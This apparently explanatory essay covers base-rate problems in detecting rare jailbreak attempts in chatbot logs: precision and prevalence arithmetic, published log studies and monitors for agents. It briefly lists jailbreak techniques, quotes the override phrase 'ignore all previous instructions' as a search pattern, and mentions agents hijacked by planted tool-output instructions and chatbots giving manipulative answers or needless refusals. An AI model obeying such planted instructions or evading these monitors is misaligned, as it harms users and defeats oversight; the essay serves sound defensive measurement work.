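# False alarms in the search for rare jailbreak attempts in chatbot logs

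## Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

A jailbreak attempt is a message or conversation in which a user tries, successfully or not, to get a chatbot to break its safety rules, such as those against helping someone make a chemical weapon. Users try this by rewording a request persuasively, translating it into a language like Zulu, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces or adding strings of odd characters to the end.

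Companies that run chatbots log far more conversations than anyone could read, and run detectors over them. A detector is any automatic system that gives conversations a numerical score for signs of a jailbreak attempt. It may be a second language model trained to classify exchanges, or a small statistical model that takes the chatbot's internal activity as input. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags any conversation whose score reaches it. The operator can then have a person read the conversation, block the reply or do nothing.

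Lowering a detector's threshold flags more jailbreak attempts but also more innocent users. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold in the usual way, by scoring a set of innocent messages and choosing the score that only 1% or 5% of them exceeded. As the threshold falls, the share of attempts flagged can rise very abruptly. With one detector and one family of attacks, it went from 11% to 100% while the share of innocent messages flagged rose only from 5.4% to 7.6%.

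### Counting the flags

An imaginary service has 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts. Its detector flags 900 of the attempts, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,000 conversations, which adds 9,990 false alarms. This means 900 of the day's 10,890 flags are right, so a flagged conversation chosen at random has about a one in twelve chance of being an attempt.

Five terms describe this running example.

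| Term | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate | share of all conversations that are attempts | 1,000 of 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Recall (in medicine, sensitivity) | share of attempts that the detector flags | 900 of 1,000 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | share of innocent conversations that the detector flags | 9,990 of 999,000 = 1% |
| Precision (in medicine, positive predictive value) | share of flags that are real attempts | 900 of 10,890 = 8.3% |
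| Flag rate | share of all conversations flagged, rightly or wrongly | 10,890 of 1,000,000 = 1.1% |

Recall is measured only on jailbreak attempts, and the false-positive rate only on innocent conversations. Precision is calculated from the flagged conversations in both groups, so it also depends on their relative size, and here the innocent group is 999 times bigger.

The detector classifies 989,910 of the million conversations correctly, an accuracy of 99.0%, but a detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.9%. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) rejects accuracy for security work because it gives correct dismissals of harmless traffic, which are plentiful and of no value, the same weight as the detection of an attack.

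If attempts were ten times rarer, at 100 a day (a prevalence of 0.01%), the same detector would flag 90 of them along with 9,999 innocent conversations, and precision would drop to 0.9%. Reviewers would have almost as many flags to read as before (10,089) but would find a tenth as many attempts. Cutting the false-positive rate helps a great deal, as the next table shows with recall held at 90%.

| False-positive rate | Prevalence 0.1% | Prevalence 0.01% |
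|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 true, 9,990 false: 8.3% precision | 90 true, 9,999 false: 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 true, 999 false: 47.4% | 90 true, about 1,000 false: 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 900 true, about 100 false: 90.0% | 90 true, about 100 false: 47.4% |

A tenfold fall in prevalence cancels a tenfold improvement in the false-positive rate. Higher prevalence, in turn, raises precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deception, works through a case with the same recall and false-positive rate but a prevalence of 1%. The defence stops 900 attacks and disturbs 990 innocent interactions, a precision of 47.6%.

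The running example is generous compared with published academic detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that work from a model's internal signals. At a false-positive rate of 1%, none averaged more than 41.6% recall across twelve families of attack. On the imaginary service, that recall would mean 416 true flags and the same 9,990 false ones, or about 4% precision. Industry detectors have lower false-positive rates, at least for narrow targets. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector at the AI company Anthropic that flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-positive rate could hardly be above 0.05%. But this detector covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the attempts it is meant to find are rarer than jailbreak attempts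 in general, and its precision can't be calculated from the flag rate alone.

### Bayes' rule and the odds form

Counting is enough for any one case. To see how precision moves when the inputs change, it is easier to have a formula, and Bayes' rule supplies it. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B:

P(attempt | flag) = P(flag | attempt) × P(attempt) / P(flag)

The left side is precision. On the right, P(flag | attempt) is recall, P(attempt) is prevalence and P(flag) is the flag rate. Flags come from two places, attempts and innocent conversations, so the flag rate is a sum of two products. With p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

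precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The running example gives 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 on top and 0.0009 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.01089 underneath, which is 8.3% again.

The odds form is handier for mental arithmetic. Odds compare the number of attempts with the number of innocent conversations, so before any flag they stand at 1 to 999. Write Bayes' rule once for "attempt" and once for "innocent", divide the first by the second, and P(flag) cancels:

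odds after a flag = odds before × (r / f)

The factor r / f is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, so a flag raises the odds that a conversation is a jailbreak attempt from 1:999 to 90:999, or about 1:11. The flag is strong evidence, but jailbreak attempts are so rare that a flagged conversation is still probably not one.

Precision depends on the starting odds in the traffic as well as the detector's likelihood ratio. So, as *HALLMARK* (2026) points out in a study of tools that check citations, a ranking of tools carries over from one prevalence to another but their precision doesn't. At a prevalence of 2%, 24 of every 25 entries flagged by one model in that study were false alarms, which implies that a flag from that model only about doubled the odds. More aggressive models had recall of at least 89% but even lower precision, under 3%, because their false-positive rates were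 much higher.

The formula also runs in reverse. For a wanted precision q, the false-positive rate has to be no higher than

f = r × p / (1 − p) × (1 − q) / q

For half the flags to be right in the running example, the false positive rate f must be about 0.09%. For 90% precision, f must be 0.9 × (1/999) × (1/9), or about 0.01%, which means flagging one innocent conversation in ten thousand. That is a hundredth of the detector's original 1%, and it raises the likelihood ratio from 90 to about 9,000.

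Better recall alone can't raise precision enough. A detector that flagged all 1,000 attempts but kept its 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 9.1%, an increase of less than one percentage point. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but usually lowers recall too, so the false-positive rate has to fall even further. At 45% recall, 90% precision requires a false-positive rate of 0.005%.

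### The base-rate fallacy

Most people don't guess anything close to 8.3%. Bar-Hillel (1980), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, defines the fallacy as a tendency to ignore base rates in favour of information about the individual case, instead of combining the two. She argues that people do this because they rank information by how relevant it seems and let the more relevant kind dominate. A flag is about one particular conversation, so it seems more relevant than the prevalence of jailbreak attempts across all conversations.

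The best-known evidence that people misjudge precision comes from medicine. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the precision of a screening mammogram at 70–80%, when the right answer was 7.8%. According to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, clinicians who receive the inputs as conditional probabilities get the answer right about 10% of the time and often mistake sensitivity for precision. Someone who hears that a jailbreak detector has "90% recall" and concludes that 90% of its flags are right is making the same mistake.

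According to *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people reason better about such problems when they see whole numbers of cases ("of 1,000 women, 10 have...") instead of percentages. But they still need the right base rate. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 family physicians, the median estimate of the chance of breast cancer before any test was 10%, fifty times the 0.2% supported by the evidence. An error that large in the base rate makes the final answer badly wrong even when the formula is correct.

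Researchers can also hide the problem without committing the fallacy, by choosing a measure that doesn't depend on prevalence. Two common ones are the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it, known as AUROC or AUC. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) drew the ROC curve for an artificial dataset with a class ratio of 1 to 100, and it looked excellent. A plot of precision against recall for the same scores showed that the detector was too imprecise for many security uses. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, where the major validation studies typically report AUC but rarely report precision at the thresholds that courts use.

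### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers ran into the same problem in the 1990s with intrusion detection, which uses software to scan a system's records for signs of a break-in. Stefan Axelsson made the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and extended it a year later in a journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He began with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that Axelsson admitted had surprised him too.

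Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably had other duties. It would produce about 1,000,000 audit records a day, which are log entries of actions on the system. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and, based on an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave, ten records per intrusion. So 20 records in a million came from attempted intrusions, a prevalence of 0.002%, which is one-fiftieth of the prevalence in the running example.

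With those inputs, even a detector that flagged every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 to reach 66% precision. Lowering recall to 70%, which he thought more realistic, would reduce precision only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to around 2%, even with perfect recall. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so this would mean 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by "its ability to suppress false alarms" than by its ability to recognise an attack.

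One officer could perhaps check a hundred alarms a day, but Axelsson expected the officer to stop checking them. His evidence came from studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, which suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false. He had no experiments from computer security.

In the 1999 version, he doubted that any detector could meet the standard. By 2000 he had test results to compare, and they were mixed. The anomaly detectors in his comparison, which flag whatever departs from normal behaviour, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. A few other systems came close, including the best performer in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. But that evaluation used simulated traffic, and recall fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors. He concluded that proving detectors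 couldn't meet the standard would take as much work as proving they could.

Axelsson's figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on input probabilities that he called subjective, so it shouldn't be applied to chatbots without adjustment. At the running example's prevalence, 70% recall and 58% precision require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. That is still strict, but the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues report suggests that at least one kind of detector can achieve it.

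### Two decades later

Erbacher, at the US Army Research Laboratory, revisited the question in 2022 for detectors that don't rely on signatures of known attacks, and found little progress. Most published false-positive rates were still around 1 in 100, with a rare exception at 1 in 1,000, so they were at least a hundred times higher than Axelsson's target.

His example is a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, a figure from 2011. That is roughly 120 million packets (the small units in which networks carry data) an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, it produces about 442,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can look into about 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

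I would take this only as an illustration of scale, since nobody would have an analyst open packets one at a time. Erbacher says the problem is less severe when counting by session, meaning a whole exchange between two machines. He also mentions the common defence that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, but says nobody has validated it. His sample is limited too. He drew it largely from the first pages of a Google Scholar search in late 2019, and he doesn't claim it is a complete survey.

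His most practical finding is that different papers use "false alarm rate" for four different quantities. For the detector in the running example, these would be the false-positive rate (1%), the share of flags that are wrong (91.7%), the share of attacks missed (10%), and the average of the first and third (5.5%). Readers therefore need to check how the authors calculated the rate.

### Messages, conversations and accounts

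As with packets and sessions, the prevalence in chatbot logs depends on whether the operator counts messages, conversations or accounts. Suppose every conversation in the running example has ten messages, and each attempt takes up just one of them. Then 1,000 of the 10,000,000 messages contain an attempt, and the prevalence falls from 0.1% to 0.01% even though users did nothing differently.

The false-positive rate changes too, but it rises. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages will flag at least one message in 9.6% of innocent ten-message conversations, if its errors are independent. They probably aren't, since a conversation about computer security is likely to trigger the detector more than once, and that would lower the figure. So a false-positive rate measured on single messages can't be used in a calculation whose other figures are for conversations.

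An account counts as guilty if any of its conversations was an attempt, so the share of guilty accounts depends on whether the operator looks at a day or a year. The rate per user can also be several times the rate per message. For another rare kind of conversation, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week.

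## Estimating how rare the attempts are

The 0.1% prevalence in the running example is an assumption. An operator has to estimate the actual prevalence, and can start with published studies of chatbot logs. Their figures range from under half a percent to over 10% because the researchers counted different things on different websites.

### Figures from public logs

Most of the figures come from three collections of real conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 language models, from a free website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains just over a million conversations from people who were given free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their chats. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that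 users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude chose to share through public links. All three teams used OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags sexual, hateful, violent and similar content. The WildChat and SHARECHAT teams also used Detoxify, an open-source classifier for toxic language.

Two other studies counted jailbreak attempts separately. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labelled 10,166 opening messages from a public demo of Vicuna, the model used in about half of the LMSYS conversations. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) searched the English part of the LMSYS logs for phrases typical of insults, threats and jailbreaks, such as "ignore all previous instructions".

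| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | conversations in which the moderation tool flagged any message, the user's or the chatbot's | 5.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | user messages that the moderation tool flagged | 6.05% |
| Zhao and colleagues | user messages that the moderation tool or Detoxify flagged | 10.46% |
| Yan and colleagues | user messages that the moderation tool flagged | 2.9% |
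| Zeng and colleagues | conversations in which the phrase list or the moderation tool flagged a user message | 6.8% |
| Zeng and colleagues | user messages with a jailbreak phrase | 0.43% |
| Lin and colleagues | toxic opening messages | 7.10% |
| Lin and colleagues | opening messages that were jailbreak attempts | 1.75% |

The estimated rate depends on whether conversations or messages are counted. In the English LMSYS logs, the same flags cover 6.8% of conversations but only 4.96% of user messages. The rate also depends on the tool. In WildChat, Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages and the moderation tool flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues read some of the messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool was missing many toxic messages.

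### Toxic content, harmful requests and jailbreak attempts

Most of these figures measure toxic content, meaning sexual, hateful, violent or abusive language. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that the moderation tool flagged were sexual. But a harmful request asks for something the chatbot shouldn't provide, and it can be worded politely. A jailbreak attempt needn't contain anything toxic either. Lin and colleagues found that the moderation tool flagged only 10.5% of the jailbreak attempts in their test data.

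A request for forbidden material that makes no effort to get round a refusal is a borderline case. The operator has to decide whether it counts as an attempt before labelling starts. In the Vicuna demo, toxic messages outnumbered jailbreak attempts four to one, so a loose definition could inflate the estimated prevalence several times over.

Some researchers have used very loose definitions of an attempt. Zheng and colleagues counted any conversation with flagged user content as a jailbreak "attempt". In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) pooled 2.2 million public conversations and classified them by toxicity score, on the grounds that a user's intent can't be reliably inferred from logs. They counted 36,288 successful jailbreaks, where both the user and the chatbot were toxic, and 73,941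 unsuccessful ones, where only the user was. Together these make up 5.0% of the conversations. This rule counts swearing at a chatbot over a wrong answer as an unsuccessful jailbreak attempt, and it misses politely worded attempts.

The two figures for jailbreak attempts, 1.75% and 0.43%, still differ by a factor of four, even though much of the data came from users of the same model. The higher figure covers two weeks in spring 2023 and only opening messages, where Zeng and colleagues found that jailbreak phrases are concentrated. Human readers can also recognise attempts that a phrase list misses because their wording isn't on it.

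Both numbers count messages, and a few persistent users can send many. The 6,403 messages with a jailbreak phrase contained only 2,199 different texts. In WildChat, a prompt called "Narotica", which users had copied from the internet, appeared 3,903 times but came from 211 users.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee unethical acts by AI agents, puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real-world traffic, but the papers it cites for this, ToxicChat and WildChat, measured toxic messages. It acknowledges in a footnote that the 8% is only a proxy, but the reason it gives is that the benchmark is about misbehaviour by models, not users. At that prevalence, the detector in its worked example, with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, has a precision of 44%. The same detector would have a precision of 14% at a prevalence of 1.75%, and under 1% at the running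 example's 0.1%.

### Who uses a public test site

Public test sites make probing easy. Neither the LMSYS site nor WildChat required an account, so users did not risk losing one. Zhao and colleagues warn that anonymity may attract people who want to write things they would avoid on a site with registration, and they note that the link to their service had spread across Reddit. The LMSYS site also offered several models with little or no safety training. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) state in *JailbreakHunter* that jailbreak attempts are typically more common on anonymous public platforms than on commercial ones, but offer no measurements to support this.

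A comparison of models within the LMSYS site gives some indirect support. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of conversations with user messages flagged for harassment ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open-source model. Most of the gap appeared in the first message, before the model had replied, so either the models attracted different users or users adapted their opening messages to the model. If audiences can differ that much within one website, they can differ at least as much between a test site and a commercial service. Zeng and colleagues also warn against treating their rates as base rates for deployed chatbots.

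ShareChat comes from commercial services, and the moderation tool flagged less than half as many of its user messages as it did in WildChat. But people choose which conversations to share, and they may well leave out the ones that would embarrass them.

Surveys count people rather than conversations, which makes jailbreaking look far more common. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 228 of roughly 900 chatbot users said they had tried to jailbreak a chatbot at some point. Attempts could still make up a very low share of conversations. If every user had 250 conversations and a quarter of users made an attempt in just one of them, 0.1% of all conversations would contain an attempt.

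An operator has to estimate the rate of jailbreak attempts from its own logs, because neither these figures nor the flag rate of Anthropic's weapons detector is a commercial provider's own estimate of that rate across all its traffic.

### Correcting the flag rate

The first number an operator has is the flag rate. In the running example it is 1.089%, almost eleven times the true prevalence, because most flags are false alarms. In general, the flag rate divided by the prevalence equals recall divided by precision. The flag rate therefore overstates prevalence whenever precision is lower than recall, as it usually is when attempts are rare.

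Counting flagged messages can also give too low an estimate. On the messages that Lin and colleagues labelled by hand, OpenAI's moderation tool had a precision of 84.3% but a recall of only 11.7%, so it flagged about one-seventh as many messages as were actually toxic.

Epidemiologists correct for both kinds of error with the Rogan–Gladen correction. With p, r and f for prevalence, recall and the false-positive rate as before, the flag rate F is

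F = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (F − f) / (r − f)

The numerator removes the false alarms that would occur if there were no attempts. Dividing by r − f then corrects for the attempts that the detector missed. In the running example, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%, which is the true rate in that example.

Unfortunately, the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The next table keeps the observed flag rate at 1.089% and changes the other inputs.

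| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed recall | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95% | 90% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.10% |
| 1.05% | 90% | 0.04% |
| 1.1% | 90% | −0.01% |
| 1% | 45% | 0.20% |

Halving the recall only doubles the estimate, but raising the false-positive rate, f, by a tenth makes the estimate negative. This happens because the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so an error of 0.05 percentage points in f is more than half of that difference. To estimate prevalence to within a fifth, the operator would have to know that f lies between about 0.98% and 1.02%, which takes a very large sample of innocent conversations.

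Even if the operator knew both rates exactly, chance would make the daily number of flags vary by about 200 in either direction, assuming the detector's errors are independent. That would move the estimate by about 0.02 percentage points.

A negative prevalence is impossible, so a negative estimate means that one of the inputs is probably wrong. Reporting the estimate as zero would hide this problem. The correction works far better when the false-positive rate is well below the prevalence. If that rate were 0.01%, a 10% error in it would change the estimate by only about 1%.

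### Auditing with labelled samples

An operator can estimate the number of attempts without knowing the false-positive rate by having people read a stratified sample of conversations. The operator divides the conversations into groups, such as flagged and unflagged, and has people label a random sample from each. The operator then multiplies the share of attempts in each sample by the size of its group and adds the results.

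Zeng and colleagues did this for flagged messages, although they used a language model as the main judge and had a person check some of its labels. Their phrase list and the moderation tool's harassment categories together flagged 3.0% of user messages. The flags were right for about 39.5% of messages flagged only by the phrase list, 35.0% of those flagged by both, and 8.1% of those flagged only by the moderation tool. Weighting these percentages by group size reduced the estimated rate of mistreatment, their term for insults, threats, jailbreaks and similar pressure aimed at the chatbot, from 3.0% to 0.90%. Jailbreak phrases were more reliable than most, with 82.4% of flags right, so their rate fell only from 0.43% to 0.35%.

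These adjustments remove false alarms but don't add missed cases. The researchers examined 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four misses. If that share held for all unflagged messages, there would be about 196,000 misses, compared with about 13,500 messages in the corrected count. I wouldn't rely on the 196,000 estimate, because 29 messages are far too few and the check used a broader definition than the 0.90% figure. But the unflagged group is so large that even a tiny share of misses can outnumber the attempts the detectors found.

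The running example has the same difficulty. Reviewers who labelled 1,000 of the 10,890 flagged conversations would find about 83 attempts and estimate that the flagged set contains about 900, give or take 180. The other 100 attempts are among the 989,110 unflagged conversations, a rate of about one in 9,900. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations would contain 0.3 attempts on average, and about three times in four it would contain none.

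Finding none doesn't prove that recall is 100%. A standard approximation, the rule of three, puts the upper 95% limit on the rate of missed attempts at 3 divided by the sample size. Here that is 0.1% of the unflagged conversations, or about 990 missed attempts. Given the 900 flagged attempts, recall could be anywhere from 48% to 100%, and prevalence anywhere from 0.09% to 0.19%. If the reviewers found one missed attempt, it would represent 330 conversations, and the recall estimate would drop to 73%. To find ten, they would have to label about 99,000 conversations.

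Labelling errors can also distort the estimate. If reviewers mistook one innocent conversation in 1,000 for an attempt, three conversations in the sample of 3,000 would be wrongly counted as misses, ten times the expected number of real ones. Such mistakes are easy to make when the answer depends on context. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), researchers who read conversations disagreed with OpenAI's moderation tool on 8% of them, including 3.4% that were toxic only in certain contexts. A second reviewer should therefore check every attempt found in the unflagged sample, which will take little time because there will be few of them.

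### Sampling by detector score

Many of the attempts that a detector misses will have scored just under the threshold, so reviewers can find more of them if the operator samples high-scoring conversations more heavily. The operator then weights each labelled conversation by the number of conversations it represents, so that the uneven sampling doesn't bias the estimate.

Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain 80 of the 100 missed attempts. Labelling a random 2,500 of them would find about ten attempts, with each labelled conversation representing eight. That leaves 500 of the original 3,000 labels for the other 969,110 conversations. Drawing all 3,000 at random from the full set of unflagged conversations would find about 0.3 attempts on average.

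But this works only if the score ranks attempts well. An attempt in a language or style that the detector doesn't recognise may score as low as a request for a recipe. If reviewers label 500 low-scoring conversations and find no attempts, the rule of three still allows for up to 5,800 misses in that group, which is a weaker guarantee than the plain random sample gives. A single attempt found among those 500 would represent 1,938 conversations and lower the recall estimate from 90% to about 31%. Operators can't use the detector's scores to decide how many low-scoring conversations to label.

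Lin and colleagues took a more drastic shortcut in their first round of labelling. They treated 4,668 of 7,599 messages as non-toxic because Perspective, another automatic toxicity tool, had given them low scores, and they read only the other 2,931. They had tested this method on 720 messages that they had labelled in full, where it missed one of 48 toxic messages. That was a reasonable test for something as common as toxic language on the Vicuna demo, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of that size would contain less than one jailbreak attempt on average.

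A second detector that works differently can help reviewers find attempts that the first one scores low, but it is less useful as a replacement for reviewers. In WildChat, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 46% of the messages that Detoxify flagged, so its recall would be about 46% if Detoxify's flags were treated as the correct labels. On the Vicuna demo, where people supplied the labels, the moderation tool's recall was 11.7%. The two sets of messages differ, but part of the gap is probably because both tools miss the same politely worded requests.

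### OpenAI's estimates for rare conversations

OpenAI faced a similar problem in October 2025, when it published a post with estimates for mental-health conversations on ChatGPT. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The post gives no figure for jailbreak attempts.

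OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement can greatly change numbers this low, and that its estimates might change materially. In a footnote, it compared the problem to testing for a rare disease and said it had to accept some false positives to get useful recall. The post doesn't give the false-positive rate or recall behind the estimates, so outsiders can't apply the Rogan–Gladen correction or tell whether OpenAI has already done something equivalent. If the 0.15% were an uncorrected flag rate, a false-positive rate of only 0.05% per user would account for a third of it.

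Because these conversations are so rare, the company tests its models on difficult cases chosen to provoke bad answers, as well as judging their responses in real traffic. It notes that the error rates from those tests don't represent average traffic. An operator could likewise run a detector on a collection of known jailbreak attempts. That would show how many of those attempts the detector catches, but not how common attempts are. Recall on real traffic could also be lower if users have found methods that aren't in the collection.

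OpenAI also warned that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its definitions and methods will change. Estimates of jailbreak attempts have the same problem. If the estimate doubles after a detector update, the operator should run the new detector on a stored sample of older conversations before concluding that users have changed their behaviour.

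## Measuring the false-positive rate on real traffic

To calculate a detector's precision, an operator needs its false-positive rate as well as a rough idea of how rare attempts are. Developers usually publish results from a test set, and most test sets contain a far higher share of attacks than chatbot logs do. Only some of those results still hold when attacks are rare.

### Test sets full of attacks

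Suppose the developers of the detector in the running example tested it on 1,000 jailbreak attempts and 1,000 innocent conversations. It would flag 900 of the attempts and 10 of the innocent conversations.

| Measure | Test set (50% attempts) | Log (0.1% attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

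F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either precision or recall is low. It drops in the log because precision drops. Accuracy goes up because nearly all the conversations in the log are innocent and the detector classifies 99% of those correctly.

The table keeps recall and the false-positive rate the same. This assumes that the attempts and innocent conversations in the test set resemble those in the log, but they often don't.

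### ROC and precision-recall curves

On a ROC curve, the horizontal axis is the false-positive rate and the vertical axis is recall. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent conversation. A detector that scores conversations at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every attempt above every innocent conversation has an AUROC of 1.

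Neither the curve nor the area under it depends on prevalence, because adding a million more innocent conversations of the same kind wouldn't change the share that scores above each threshold.

AUROC is therefore good for comparing how well detectors rank conversations, but it can be high even when a detector does poorly at the thresholds an operator could use in practice. A detector that scores 1% of innocent conversations above every attempt and the other 99% below every attempt has an AUROC of 0.99. On the imaginary service, it would raise 9,990 false alarms before it flagged any attempt, and its precision could never exceed 9.1%. False-positive rates below 0.1% matter most at this prevalence, but they take up only a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so they barely affect the area.

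A precision-recall curve shows the problem if researchers draw it for the prevalence in the log instead of the one in the test set. They can do this by using the formula from the first section to calculate precision from the recall and false-positive rate at each threshold. The area under the curve, often called average precision, also depends on prevalence. A detector that guesses has an average precision about equal to the prevalence, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance on a balanced test set but far better than chance when 0.1% of conversations are attempts.

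### Detectors for hijacked AI agents

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) made this calculation for detectors that monitor AI agents. Their data are records of agents' calls to tools such as e-mail or a payment service, not chat logs. The detectors look for signs that an agent is following instructions an attacker planted in a tool's output. The rates they measured don't apply to jailbreak attempts, but prevalence has the same effect.

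In an initial audit of eleven published evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. Six included no test on data from a second source.

They then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic traces. The test set had 831 attacked traces and 825 innocent ones. Of the innocent traces, 225 were hard negatives, which resemble attacks, like a security researcher's question in a chat log. For the detectors they trained, they set the threshold in advance at the score that 80% of the attacks in the training data reached. They used the existing decision rule for AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request.

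| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool use and behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

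Abbasi and colleagues give the 0.1% result only for the logistic regression, and the other values in that column are calculated with the same formula. At 2% prevalence, the logistic regression raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one, despite an AUROC that many readers would consider good. Its average precision fell from 0.523 at 10% prevalence to 0.232 at 2%.

Precision also depended on which innocent traces were in the test. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary innocent traces and 38.7% of hard negatives. At the same threshold and 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if every innocent trace were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were a hard negative. The 7.6% in the table is for a mix with 27% hard negatives.

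The detector also flagged 21.8% of failed attacks. These flags count as false positives in this study because the agent wasn't hijacked, but they would be correct for a jailbreak detector, which should catch failed attempts too.

The thresholds didn't carry over to unfamiliar data either. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names to imitate an agent with new tools, the false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7% for the logistic regression and from 4.5% to 73.7% for the neural network. The network had ranked traces better than the logistic regression, but did worse once roughly half the tools were unfamiliar. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed this and kept the network's false-positive rate between 5% and 7%.

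No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, a set of recorded agent runs. The AUROC of one that used word frequencies fell from 0.999 on AgentDrift to 0.520 on AgentDojo, because it had learned the templates behind AgentDrift's synthetic traces. AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither collection, had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. But its false-positive rate with Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 3.8% on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift, so its precision at 2% prevalence was 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

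The 32% estimate has a wide interval, from 20% to 59%, partly because there were only 392 innocent traces from AgentDojo. The researchers also planned most of their analyses after seeing earlier versions of the results, although they registered the AlignmentCheck predictions beforehand.

### Language models as judges

Many jailbreak detectors are language models prompted to judge a conversation. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested such judges on a different task, spotting manipulation such as covert advertising or false claims of expertise in chatbots' answers. For each of ten kinds of manipulation, they used about 400 answers, roughly half of them manipulative.

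GPT-4.1 detected needless refusals on safety grounds with 99% recall and 82% precision on this set, but it flagged 24% of the innocent answers. Srivastav and colleagues recalculated precision with Bayes' rule and found that it fell sharply at 5% prevalence. Their rates imply a precision of 18% at 5% prevalence, 3.9% at 1% and 0.4% at 0.1%.

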